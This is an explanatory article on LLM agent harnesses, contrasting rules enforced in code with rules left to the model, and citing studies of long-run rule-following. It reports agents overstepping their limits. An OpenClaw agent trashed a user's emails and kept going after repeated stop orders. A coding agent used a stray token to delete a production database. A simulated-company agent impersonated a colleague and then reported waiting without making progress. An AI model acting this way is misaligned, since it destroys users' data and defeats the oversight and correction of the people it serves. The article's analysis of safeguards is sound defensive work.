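# Architectures for LLM agents: what is fixed in code and what is left to the model

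## Agents, harnesses and the line between code and model

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot look up an order, send an email or change a file. An LLM agent is a language model that ordinary software calls in a loop. The software sends the model a description of the task, carries out the action the model proposes and returns the result, and the loop continues until the task is finished or something else ends the run. Companies use agents to write code, operate web browsers, search documents and answer customers.

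The software around the model is called the harness, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) assign language understanding, reasoning, planning and proposing actions to the model. They assign nearly everything else to the harness, which assembles the text the model receives, executes actions, stores state and handles checks and recovery. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide the harness into eight components, including tools, memory, permissions, the sandbox (a walled-off environment for the agent's code) and the runtime that handles timeouts and retries. They cite a programming benchmark on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved one of 50 tasks in one harness and six in another. The sixfold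 ratio deserves little weight because the counts are small and the comparison did not hold computing effort equal, but other comparisons they collect also suggest that the harness affects performance.

Whoever builds a harness has to decide which decisions in a run are made by code and which by the model. If code makes them all, the result is a conventional program with a language model attached, and it cannot adapt to cases nobody foresaw. Leaving them all to the model lets the agent try anything, but then its operator cannot guarantee anything about what it will do.

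### The loop, line by line

Take an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. It has three tools: one looks up an order, one issues a refund, one sends the customer a message. Without its error handling, the harness might look like this, with a note at each line of who decides:

```
record = [instructions, goal, request]        # code
for step in range(MAX_STEPS):                 # code: cap on steps
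    prompt = build_input(record, tools)       # code: what the model reads
    action = call_model(prompt)               # MODEL: tool, arguments, or "closed"
    if action == "closed": break              # MODEL judges, code obeys
    if permitted(action, record):             # code: hard constraints
        result = execute(action)              # code
    else:
        result = "refused"                    # code
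    record.append((action, result))           # code
    if over_budget(record): break             # code: tokens, time, money
```

`call_model` returns only text, which might be a request to run the refund tool on order 4417 for $60. No money moves until `execute` runs. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, about its own product, bases its whole argument on this separation. The model can affect the outside world only through the software that runs the tools, so the post argues that the controls belong there.

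The labels are slightly too simple in two places. The test for "closed" is a branch in code, but the model alone supplies the condition. And when the record grows too long for the model to read, many harnesses have a model summarise the older part. `build_input` then depends on a model to decide which of the agent's instructions to keep, and that decision matters a good deal.

This loop is usually traced to ReAct, a 2022 method in which the model writes out a thought before it acts and reads the result before it continues. In *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents*, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2025) show that the pattern is much older. Soar and ACT-R, two long-running attempts to build a general architecture for intelligence, and the "belief-desire-intention" (BDI) family of agents all have a fixed cycle of observing, deciding and acting. This cycle is part of the architecture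 and is separate from the knowledge used in each decision. ReAct reproduces most of this but leaves out one step. A BDI agent explicitly commits to an intention, and a further process reconsiders the commitment as circumstances change. Nothing in the basic ReAct loop prompts the model to check whether its current plan is still worth pursuing. Wray and colleagues leave it as an empirical question whether adding the step would help.

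### Four things to keep apart

The refund agent needs a limit on what it may pay out, a stated purpose, a way to act, and a way to tell when a case is over. These are easy to confuse, and much of agent design involves keeping them separate.

The refund limit is a hard constraint, meaning that code enforces it and no model output can override it. For example, if the function `permitted` rejects any refund above $200 and the model outputs a call for a $900 refund, the code does not run the refund tool and returns a refusal to the model.

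The goal is written in words, such as "resolve the complaint fairly, in line with our returns policy". The reason for using a language model is that nobody can write "fairly" as a function. Rules can also be written in words. For example, "Check that the parcel is really lost before you offer money" is a soft constraint, which holds only as far as the model follows it.

An agent's tools determine what it can do through its harness. An agent without a tool for changing delivery addresses, for example, cannot change one that way, whatever it writes.

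Self-assessment is the agent's own judgement of its progress or success. Here the harness treats the case as closed when the model says it is, but the model may be wrong. For example, it may have written that it issued a refund when the payment system had returned an error.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a task as S = (G, I, A, B), where G is a condition on the final state, I a set of invariants that must hold throughout the run, A the set of authorised actions and B a budget. A run completes the task if G holds at the end. To comply with policy, it must also use only actions in A and maintain the invariants. The refund limit and the tool list help to define A. The definition does not include self-assessment, which is an estimate of whether G holds. The refund agent needs this estimate because no program can compute whether "the complaint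 is resolved".

The separation between code and model is easy to lose. If a shop tells the model "you may exceed $200 if you are confident the customer is right", and its code accepts the model's stated confidence, the $200 limit is no longer a hard constraint because it depends on the model's assessment of itself.

### A rule in the prompt and a rule in the code

Suppose the shop skips `permitted` and instead writes "never refund more than $200" in the instructions. Gertler and colleagues say that such guidance is text for the model to read and doesn't enforce anything. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-as-Code* that a model samples each output from a probability distribution, so it follows a rule only with some probability. An `if` statement takes its branch exactly when its condition is true, however many steps the agent has already run.

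The difference grows with the length of the run. Let the model obey the rule at 99.5% of steps, which sounds reliable. If the steps are independent, the chance that the rule survives 200 of them is

0.995^200 ≈ 0.37,

so nearly two runs in three break it somewhere. The odds fall below even at step 139. To get through 200 steps with 95% probability, the model would have to obey at about 99.974% of them, or one lapse in some 3,900 steps. Wang and colleagues do the same sum for 99% reliability and reach even odds at 69 steps.

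The only steps that count here are those where the model could break the rule. An agent that takes 200 steps but issues four refunds has four such steps. If it follows the rule at each one with 99.5% probability, its chance of following it throughout the run is 0.995^4, or about 98%. But these steps also add up across runs, and a busy shop handles thousands of cases.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that steps fail independently. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding a useful null model but not a confirmed law, and the evidence it reviews suggests that runs either go well or fail badly. Wang and colleagues add that dependence between steps can make the true figure much higher or lower than the formula's.

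There is a fair amount of evidence that one error makes the next more likely. Figures collected by Wang and colleagues show that in SWE-agent, an early coding agent, GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of that gap is due to task difficulty, since hard files produce failed edits in the first place. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls the effect self-conditioning. In a manual reading of failures on three agent benchmarks, roughly 20%, 33% and 48% resembled self-conditioning, though judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

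More surprisingly, a correct step can do the same thing. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 small open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) queues of ten requests. In one of the three task types, the requests were refunds. The seventh refund was over the approval limit and lacked a manager's approval, so the model should have held it back. The third was either an ordinary refund or one over the limit that a named manager had approved, so approving it was correct in both versions. When the third request was the approved exception, the models became more likely to approve the seventh. Pooled over the three task types, the share of runs without a violation fell from 94.5% to 47.1% in the worst model and from 100% to 99.7% in the least affected. These results show fairly directly that steps are not independent,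 but they are not a clean test of whether models obey a written rule, because the prompt did not state the limit and the models had to infer each item's status from its record.

The formula can also overestimate the risk, as the same experiment shows. Qwen3.5-4B approved the forbidden item about 30% of the time after the exception. At that rate, ten independent tries would produce at least one violation 97% of the time. When Tian and colleagues sent the same request ten times, each in a new session, they found at least one violation about 45% of the time. Approval rates differ between items, and if a model nearly always approves some and nearly always rejects others, repeating the request adds little risk.

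Models can also become less likely to obey an instruction as the conversation grows. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) used formatting rules as stand-ins for company policy. Mistral Large 3 obeyed "never use bullet points" in 73% of its replies at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included a required incident number every time. Gemma 4 31B's compliance hardly declined. The paper did not test whether compliance with a rule about money would decline as quickly as compliance with a rule about bullet points.

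The summarising inside `build_input` can also remove rules the model is meant to follow. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) put rules in the conversation and tested seven models before and after the harness condensed the history. No model broke a rule while it was in full view. After one deliberately tight summary, the pooled violation rate was 30%, and the rate for a rule against purchases above $100 rose by 43 points. The summary seems to have caused violations by omitting the rule. Chen examined 81 of these episodes further. The agent never broke the rule in the 18 where the summary kept it, but did so in 40% of the 63 where the summary dropped it. Rules were not lost when they were in the system message, which contains standing instructions and which some harnesses preserve unchanged. Code cannot make the model obey a soft constraint, but it can keep the rule in the model's input. When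 Chen's harness restored the rule after every summary, violations returned to zero in all seven models.

Recovery also affects the calculation. Wang and colleagues sketch a model in which each step has a 3% chance of contaminating a clean run, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing for good. Without recovery, about one run in ten avoids failure for 100 steps. If a contaminated run has a 25% chance per step of getting clean again, about six in ten do. The parameters are invented, but it is reasonable to conclude that recovering from ordinary slips, such as looking up the wrong order, makes long runs more reliable. This applies less to a mistaken refund, because the money has gone.

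The 37% therefore doesn't predict the figure for any particular agent, which could be higher or lower. No such figure applies to the ceiling in `permitted`, because the comparison with $200 gives the same result at every step, whatever the record contains.

### What code can get wrong

That guarantee covers only the rules someone has written in code. "At most $200" is easy to write, but "only for reasonable complaints" is hard, so the usual workaround is to have the model fill in a field, such as `reason = "parcel lost"`, and let code check it. This is still a soft constraint, because the model supplies the fact being checked. The AWS post rightly distinguishes a customer's tier, which can come from a signed login token that the model cannot alter, from quantities and product types, which come from the model's own request. A refund ceiling still works when the model supplies the amount, because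 the shop will pay the amount in the request.

The rule may also be wrong. One refund rule in the post requires the customer to be both a Gold and a Platinum member. Its writer meant "or", so the rule permits nothing. In another example, one rule allows Gold customers refunds under $100, while a second forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. Prohibitions take precedence, so no Gold customer gets a refund. A shop would hear about these errors quickly, but it might not hear about a discount rule for orders of "at least 100 or fewer than 100" items, which lets every order through. Amazon's software translates rules into logical formulas and automatically finds contradictions and conditions that exclude nothing. It can't detect that a consistent limit of $2,000 should have been $200.

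A subtler mistake is to write a rule for single requests when the limit should cover several together. According to the software news site InfoQ (2026), Cedar, the language used in these examples, evaluates one request at a time. Teams often want to limit a sequence of requests, and five $200 refunds on the same order all pass a $200 ceiling. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes an extension that lets a rule depend on earlier actions in a session, such as a prior approval, a count within a time window, or a running total. In the loop above, `permitted` takes the record as an argument so that it can check earlier actions too. If a customer came back in five separate sessions, the shop would presumably need to keep the total outside the session record.

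### Caps, and what they miss

The simplest hard constraints end a run. Qi and colleagues assign the step limit and the stopping checks to the program, even for open-ended tasks in which the model picks every step. The program might limit the refund agent to 75 cycles, an hour, a set number of tokens (the word fragments models read and write) and two dollars in model fees.

A step cap ends an endless loop, but it does not check what the steps do, and an agent can issue a wrong refund in a single cycle. The cap also cannot distinguish a hard task from a run that has gone wrong. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into eighty. A cap of forty would stop both an agent going in circles and one that was about to recover.

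A token cap limits a run whose record keeps growing, since the harness resends the record to the model every cycle, but an agent that gives short, idle replies can run for a long time before reaching the cap. A time cap stops an agent when a tool hangs, but it also stops one that is properly waiting for a slow warehouse, and it leaves a fast agent enough time to do a lot of damage. A money cap is closest to what the shop cares about, but it usually counts only the model's fees. The request for a $200 refund may cost about a cent in fees, so payouts need their own running total.

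Any of these can also trigger between two actions that belong together, for example after the refund but before the message telling the customer about it. The harness then needs somewhere to send the case. Wang and colleagues count a specified handover to a person as a safe way to end, but not as completing the task.

A released run shows that a cap on steps or time can fail to address the underlying problem. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, so a cap of 100 steps or one hour would not have stopped it. A cap of 50 steps would have cut the waiting short, but only after the agent had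 renamed the account. To catch the waiting itself, the harness would have to search the record for signs that the agent was stuck, meaning that it kept acting without getting closer to its goal.

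## Workflows written in code that call the model for single steps

In the refund loop, the model picks every step, and the code can only refuse a step or end the run. In the opposite design, an ordinary program fixes the order of the steps and calls the model only to read, judge or write something. *STAGE* (2026), which describes a system for company procedures, states the principle as "the LLM owns local meaning while code owns control".

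One example is the Source Code Agent, which Qiu, Ye and colleagues built at Alibaba and describe in *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025). An expert's procedure is written as source code, called a blueprint, which an engine runs in a sandbox. The code determines when to call the model, what to send it and what form the answer must take. If an answer has the wrong form, the code can retry with a changed prompt or take another branch.

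### A server that runs out of memory

One of their examples is a Java program that crashes because it has run out of memory. An experienced engineer checks the memory statistics, copies the program's memory to a file if the area for long-lived objects is full, and searches the copy for whatever is filling it. An agent that plans for itself might get there too, but more slowly and by a different route each time. Alibaba's blueprint for this job has 332 lines. A much reduced version, with invented names and thresholds, might look like this:

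```
def diagnose(server):
    stats = run_jstat(server)                # code: memory statistics
    if stats.old_generation < 0.95:          # code: branch
        return hand_to_engineer(stats)
    if server.in_service:                    # code: precondition
        raise UnsafeAction("still serving users")
    dump = run_jmap(server)                  # code: copy the memory
    suspects = find_suspects(dump)           # code
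    if not suspects:                         # code: postcondition
        raise NoEvidence("no suspects in the dump")
    cause = call_model(EXPLAIN, suspects)    # MODEL
    ticket = call_model(WRITE_TICKET, cause) # MODEL
    return send_for_review(ticket)           # code, then a person
```

The first lines don't need a model. They compare one number with a threshold and pass the case to an engineer if the memory area isn't full.

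The next check is a hard constraint. Copying a Java program's memory freezes the program until the copy finishes, so the code first checks whether the server is still serving users. If it is, `raise` stops the function and reports a named error. The model's output cannot affect this check because the program has not called the model yet.

The second `raise` protects the model's input. When Qiu and colleagues removed a similar check from their workflow, the workflow continued with an empty result and reported a memory leak that did not exist.

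After both checks, the model receives only a list of suspects and has no access to the server. Its explanation may still be wrong, so a person reviews every draft ticket. Reviewers accept about 60% of the drafts unchanged.

When a check fails here, the run stops at a named line, and the engineer on call can see which assumption failed. In the refund loop, the harness instead returned the refusal to the model, which could try something else.

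Code can fix a workflow's possible paths while the model's answer determines which one is taken. For example, the code might prompt the model to say whether a log shows a leak or a busy day, then take one of two branches depending on the reply. Qiu and colleagues let developers branch on the content of a model's answer in this way, so their claim that the model never decides the workflow's path is slightly too strong.

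### What Alibaba measured

The first version of the paper used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer talks to an agent that has a company's database, tools and written policy. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Source Code Agent completed 77.0% of the retail tasks and 56.0% of the airline tasks, compared with 69.2% and 46.0% when the same model called the tools directly. The paper reports an average improvement of 10.1 points, but the gains of 7.8 and 10.0 points average 8.9.

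Qiu and colleagues credit most of the gain to a "double check", a coded step that intercepts a proposed action, compares it with the policy and has the model reconsider. In their ablation (a test that adds the parts one at a time), this step raises the average from 49.3% to 61.0%. They state that every row used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the two rows before the double check exactly match the scores they report elsewhere for GPT-4o and the older Claude 3 Sonnet. The increase therefore probably includes a change of model. Compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet calling tools directly, the coded structure and the double check together add 3 to 5 points in retail and 4 to 10 in airline. These are ranges because two rows of the ablation have the same label but different scores.

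A later version of the paper uses TravelPlanner, a benchmark that asks for itineraries within a budget and a list of commonsense constraints. It reports a pass rate of 35.56%, against 18.00% for ATLAS, a multi-agent planner using the same model, and a fall in constraint violations from 275 to 11. The paper attributes these gains to enforcing the rules in code, because putting the same rules in the model's prompt did not produce the same gains. These figures also have problems. A rate of 35.56% matches 64 out of 180 and cannot come from the 1,000 tasks the paper says it used, and 11 violations are hard to reconcile with a commonsense pass rate of about 54%. Coded checks plausibly helped on both benchmarks, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

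The figures from Alibaba's own operations are before-and-after comparisons without a control group, but a specific mechanism could explain them. In a second workflow, which sorts crashes of a mobile app, the share of false tickets fell from about 30% to 8%. The workflow now stops when it cannot match a crash to a source file or finds no recent code change that could have caused it. In those cases, the free-form agent used earlier would invent a plausible cause. In the Java workflow, unsafe actions fell from about six a quarter to none.

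Someone has to write the code for each workflow, and the blueprint for a leave request alone has 87 lines. A model can draft this code in dialogue with a person. Qiu and colleagues report that more than 90% of 53 workflows written this way passed within five rounds, meaning that they compiled, satisfied their own checks on a trial task and got a reviewer's approval. Some of the rest failed because the business rules contradicted each other, and the owners of those rules had to resolve the contradictions first.

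*Compiled AI* (2026) goes further and has the model write the workflow once, using about 9,600 tokens in its test. The validated code then does all the orchestration. However, the model must plan before it has seen any real input. *AgentOrch* (2026) compared models that wrote a complete workflow in advance with models that acted step by step, using the same procedures and tools. Acting step by step was more accurate for every model, although newer generations generally wrote better workflows. A model can evidently do much of the work of writing a workflow for an expert, but the lower accuracy is a reason to have the expert review it.

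### Executing a rule instead of requesting it

A model follows written rules only with some probability, so Qi and colleagues want the program to execute a workflow's rules. Their example is a task that fetches eight web pages, summarises each and writes a report. If the model controls the loop, it may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. A `for` loop in the program visits all eight pages, and the model only writes the summaries. The loop guarantees that all eight summaries get written, but they may still be inaccurate.

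In these programs, a function can ask the model which stage should come next and pass the reply to a branch that lists the permitted stages. The functions it calls can also call the model. Each call receives the full context of the functions that called it, plus short summaries of finished work. The model's input therefore grows with the depth of nesting rather than with the number of steps.

Qi and colleagues built an agent that operates a desktop computer and tested it on OSWorld, a benchmark of such tasks. They did not measure rule-following. The agent scored 86.8% in at most 15 steps, while the best system on the public leaderboard scored 80.4% with up to 100. These totals are probably not comparable, because the agent targets only three kinds of task and the leaderboard totals appear to cover more. Scores for each kind of task are a better guide. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent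 scored 93.5% on browser tasks, 80.0% on tasks across several applications and 100% on operating-system tasks. The leaderboard lists the same model without their program at 78.5%, 60.2% and 91.7%. The gains are large, but Qi and colleagues did not test their own tools and prompts with the model controlling the loop, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from moving the loop into code.

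Lwin and Kumar (2026), in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, made the same kind of comparison on another task, translating programs from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. They kept the model, prompts and tools the same and changed only whether code or the model chose the order of steps, the retries and the stopping point. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the translations gave the right output on 96.6% of test cases under code control and 96.4% under model control, and the gaps for two other models were about as small. The share of runs in which the translation passed every test was 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points higher under model control. Code control used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens. For one group of programs, a successful translation cost about $40 under code control and more than $140 under model control. Moving control into code mainly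 lowered the cost, and it also somewhat improved the results of the worst runs.

### When the model's answer is invalid

When the model gives an unusable answer, a coded workflow can stop, as the Java example does, or ask again. *Towards Trustworthy Multi-Turn LLM Agents via Behavioral Guidance* (Gürsun, 2026) describes a third option. A validity check tests the action the model proposes. If the action breaks a constraint, the program lists every valid action and takes the first or a random one.

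Gürsun tested this with GPT-4.1-mini on Wordle, a game in which the player has six guesses at a five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are right. Without the check, the model often restated the clues correctly and then guessed a word that contradicted them. Showing it examples of successful games did not help. Adding the check helped the model win more often and in fewer turns. The program immediately corrected over 60% of invalid guesses on average. The paper does not explain why this figure isn't close to 100%, even though a program with the full word list should find a valid word whenever one exists.

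Wordle suits this method unusually well because a program can list all the valid guesses, and any word that fits every clue is a decent guess. For the refund agent, code could list every amount from one cent to $200, but refunding the first amount on the list would make no sense. The fallback can ensure that an action is permitted, but most jobs also require judging which permitted action is a good one.

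### Two accounts from practice

In *Building an internal agent*, Will Larson describes how engineers at the company Imprint posted proposed code changes in a chat channel for review, but often forgot to add the ":merged:" symbol once a change was merged. Larson prompted a model to do this in four steps: read the last ten messages, extract the links, look up each change's status, and mark the finished ones. This mostly worked, but people couldn't rely on the symbol because the model sometimes added it to changes that hadn't been merged, and then nobody reviewed them.

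Larson's team added a setting, `coordinator: script`, that lets a Python program run the workflow with the same tools and permissions the model had. The program can still call a model where it needs one. The team still starts every workflow with the model in charge, then rewrites those that prove too slow or unreliable. A coding model can almost always turn the prompt into a script on the first attempt. This order seems sensible because the steps are clear from the prompt by then, but somebody has to notice the errors first.

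In Salesforce's Agent Script language, an author writes two kinds of instruction in the same file. The platform executes logic instructions as code and calls the model for prompt instructions. In the company's bank-transfer example, code checks that the customer has given two accounts and a positive amount, compares the amount with a limit, and fetches the balance. If everything passes, the code sets `validation_passed` to true. Until then, an `available when` clause keeps the transfer tool off the model's list of tools. The tool takes the accounts and amount from stored variables, so the model does not retype them. The model handles the conversation, for instance by offering the customer choices when a transfer is over the limit. One choice is to split the transfer into smaller ones, so the limit evidently applies to each transfer and not to the total.

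Salesforce warns developers never to let the model set the variable that opens the gate. The shop's $200 limit failed for the same reason once it depended on the model's stated confidence. Code in `before_reasoning`, the block that runs before the model, runs again after every tool call, so a payment placed there may go through twice. Code in the block that runs after the model is skipped if the platform shows an action's output directly to the user. The model may also choose which part of the script handles a request. Salesforce publishes no measurements with this guidance, but the guidance shows that whether code always runs depends on the platform's rules.

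### The case for letting the model lead

Strands Agents, a toolkit from AWS, relies on the model to choose the steps instead of a fixed workflow. Its developers say AWS teams found that elaborate workflows designed for earlier models hindered newer ones. A fixed workflow can handle only the cases its author foresaw, while a capable model can look for an alternative when a request to another system fails, or work out how to use its tools to help a customer who asks something unexpected. The developers give no measurements to support this, and they also offer fixed graphs of steps for cases where compliance requires a set order.

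A later post, Strands Agents' *What We Learned from One Year of Building Production Agents*, adds that workflows become outdated as models improve. Its example is a system that writes a report on server alarms. The older design uses three agents in a fixed order, one to list the alarms, one to fetch the logs and one to format the report. The newer design gives a single agent two tools and a short prompt, and its owner only has to change the model's name when a better model comes out. The post doesn't compare the quality of the reports the two designs produce.

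The builders' real evidence is an experiment by AWS engineer Clare Liguori, reported in Strands Agents' *How Steering Hooks Achieved 100% Agent Accuracy Where Prompts and Workflows Failed*. A library agent had to renew books under four rules: check that nobody has recalled the book, use the borrower's real card number, renew for at most 30 days, and keep an encouraging tone. Liguori tested five versions of the agent, running each one 100 times on each of six scenarios. The version with no instructions about the rules passed 15.7% of its runs overall. The other four appear below, with the percentage of runs that passed.

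| Scenario | Short instructions | Detailed written procedure | Fixed workflow | Model-led loop with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary renewal | 87 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Request for 90 days | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Recalled book | 87 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong card number | 57 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Request to be rude | 64 | 100 | 87 | 100 |
| "What books do I have?" | 100 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
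| All runs | 82.5 | 99.8 | 80.8 | 100 |

The fixed workflow lost mostly because of one scenario, in which the user only asked a question. Liguori had designed the workflow for renewals, and it failed there. Its pass rate on the other five scenarios was 96.6%. A first step that separates questions from renewals would presumably fix most of this, but Liguori points out that a user may also ask what books they have and then ask the agent to renew them all, and that each such case adds another branch.

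In the winning version, the model chose the order of steps, but plain Python code inspected each attempted renewal. If the agent had not checked the book's status, the code cancelled the call and returned an instruction on what to do first. A second model checked the tone. This result therefore supports Qi and colleagues on rules and Strands on planning. The winning version had only one fewer failure in 600 runs than the written procedure, though it used about a third as many input tokens. Zero failures in 600 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.5% on the six scenarios tested, and the experiment provides little evidence about other scenarios.

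### Which tasks the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence for code control comes from jobs that a company repeats many times and whose steps it knows in advance, such as diagnosing a crash, translating a program or marking finished changes. The COBOL programs also came with their own tests, which Lwin and Kumar say may make the fixed pipeline look better than it is. Strands' evidence comes from a conversation in which the user decides the task. Each side mostly accepts that the other approach suits some tasks. Qi and colleagues do not argue for code control in open-ended research, Qiu and colleagues recommend general-purpose agents for rapidly changing problems, and Liguori recommends fixed workflows for linear processes with little variation in their inputs.

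Written procedures with many branches are harder cases. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) tested these directly by giving four models business procedures, such as classifying dangerous goods, from 13 fields. In one condition, the model had the whole procedure in its prompt. In the other, a server released each step only after the model had reported on the previous one. Over 15,475 trials, the smallest model, Ministral 3 8B, gained most from receiving one step at a time. It called at least half of the expected tools in 95% of runs, up from 76%, and its rate of correct answers backed by those calls rose by 6.5 points.

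The three stronger models lost between 2.5 and 4.7 points of plain accuracy when they could not see later steps. Averaged over all four models, correct answers backed by tool calls fell by 21.6 points on a video-classification procedure with many branches, but rose by 39.8 points on one for detecting faked traffic. The losses give the Strands position some support, since capable models do seem to use their view of the whole procedure. Fixing the order of steps also keeps any mistakes the author made in that order. In a pilot, one customer-service procedure checked whether to escalate a case before checking whether it was already resolved. The step-by-step version scored 14 points lower until an automated reviser swapped the two checks.

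Accuracy alone overstates how well the models did, however. On a procedure for verifying business customers, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers under the full prompt came from runs that skipped the prescribed verification. A bank with a legal duty to check would count those as failures. Step-by-step release cut the share to between 0% and 8%, but it made two of the stronger models slightly less likely to call every expected tool in a run.

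For a procedure like that, the designer can let the model choose the order of steps and still put the verification in code, as Liguori did with the book's status. Liguori put the 30-day limit in AWS's policy software, between the agent and its tools, so it applies whatever order the model chooses.

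## Deletions in 2026 and permission checks outside the model

The 30-day limit held in Liguori's tests because software outside the model enforced it. In early 2026, two people gave agents written rules and wide access without such software, and both agents deleted data that nobody had told them to delete.

### An inbox and a lost instruction

Summer Yue directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 she was tidying her email with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions by chat message. According to posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, she asked it to check another inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete", and added "don't action until I tell you to".

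The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw condensed the conversation to make room, and Yue says this lost her instruction to wait. The agent began clearing the inbox with shell commands, one of which included the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue asked what it was doing and then told it three times to stop. It carried on until she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes. In *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, Landymore quotes a later message in which the agent admitted to trashing and archiving hundreds of emails.

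Yue's explanation fits Chen's finding that agents sometimes break a rule once a summary has dropped it, but nobody has confirmed the explanation. Another user suggested that the agent had standing instructions to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue replied that she had deleted all the instructions of that kind she could find but might have missed one. The agent said that it remembered the rule and had violated it, which seems to contradict Yue's explanation that the rule was lost. But Yue had just asked whether it remembered, which put the rule back in the model's context, so the agent could have given that answer even if the summary had dropped the rule.

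The rule against acting was only a chat message. The agent had much wider access than its task required. It could run shell commands and had a mail program that could move messages to the trash. Code that held every such command until Yue approved it would have stopped the first one. A login that could only read mail would have been simpler still, since she wanted only a list of suggestions at that stage.

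Stopping the agent also depended on wording. Commenters quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* pointed out that OpenClaw's code recognises a plain "stop". Yue had written "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", and evidently none of these matched. Within days, OpenClaw (2026) published release notes adding "stop openclaw", the exact phrase "do not do that" and stop words in other languages to the list of recognised phrases. The phrase must still be the whole message, so "Stop don't do anything" would probably still reach the model as ordinary text. A button that ends the process would avoid the problem.

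Afterwards the agent told Yue that it had saved a "hard rule" to its memory: show the plan, get approval, then execute. OpenClaw's memory file survives the condensing step, so this rule is less likely to be lost than the first one, but it is still a soft constraint.

### A database and a token

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Jer Crane describes how a coding agent deleted the live data of PocketOS, the company he founded, whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026 the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. This required a token, a string of characters that proves the sender's authority, and the agent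 found one in a file unrelated to its task. A single request then took nine seconds to delete the production database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. Railway later recovered the data, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

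The project's written rules prohibited guessing, and the tool's instructions prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program for managing versions of code, so the second rule did not literally cover a database volume. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had broken every principle it was given. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is better read as a plausible reconstruction, because a model asked why it did something will produce a reason whether or not that reason influenced the action.

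Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it carried authority over the whole account. Crane says that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says that Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but had not made the choice obvious. Even a narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. If the domains belonged to the live site, the token had to work in production, and most of the scopes Abdelwahab lists limit only where a token works, not what it can do there. A check on the operation would have refused the request, because a token that may only change domains cannot delete a volume.

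Railway chose a different fix and delayed deletions made through its API, the interface that programs use. The API used to delete at once, while the dashboard already had a 48-hour delay. Now the delay applies to both, and to backups too. It doesn't block any deletion, but it gives the owner time to undo a mistake, whatever caused it. Crane also wants a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a text message to a person.

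Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through a separate Railway server with a fixed set of tools, and says this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. But an agent that also has a shell and finds a token on disk can still call the API directly, as this one did. Better models have not ended such accidents. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

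### Three gates in front of a deletion

A permission layer is code that inspects each proposed action before the harness executes it. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, describe one with three gates, which they kept fixed while they compared other parts of their harness. Written as the function `permitted` from the refund loop, with details invented for illustration, it might look like this:

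```
def permitted(action, record):
    path = resolve(action.path)              # follow links and ".."
    if not inside(path, PROJECT_ROOT):       # gate 1: path guard
        return refuse("outside the project")
    if action.changes_file:                  # gate 2: read before write
        if path not in record.hashes:
            return refuse("read the file first")
        if hash_of(path) != record.hashes[path]:
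            return refuse("file has changed since you read it")
    verdict = classify(action)               # gate 3: allow, ask or deny
    if verdict == "ask":
        return ask_person(action)
    return verdict == "allow"
```

Suppose an agent sends a request to delete `data/current/customers.db`. The path appears to be inside the project, but `current` may be a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. The path guard follows the link to find the file's real location before deciding whether to allow the deletion. If the link leads to a shared production folder, the guard rejects the request.

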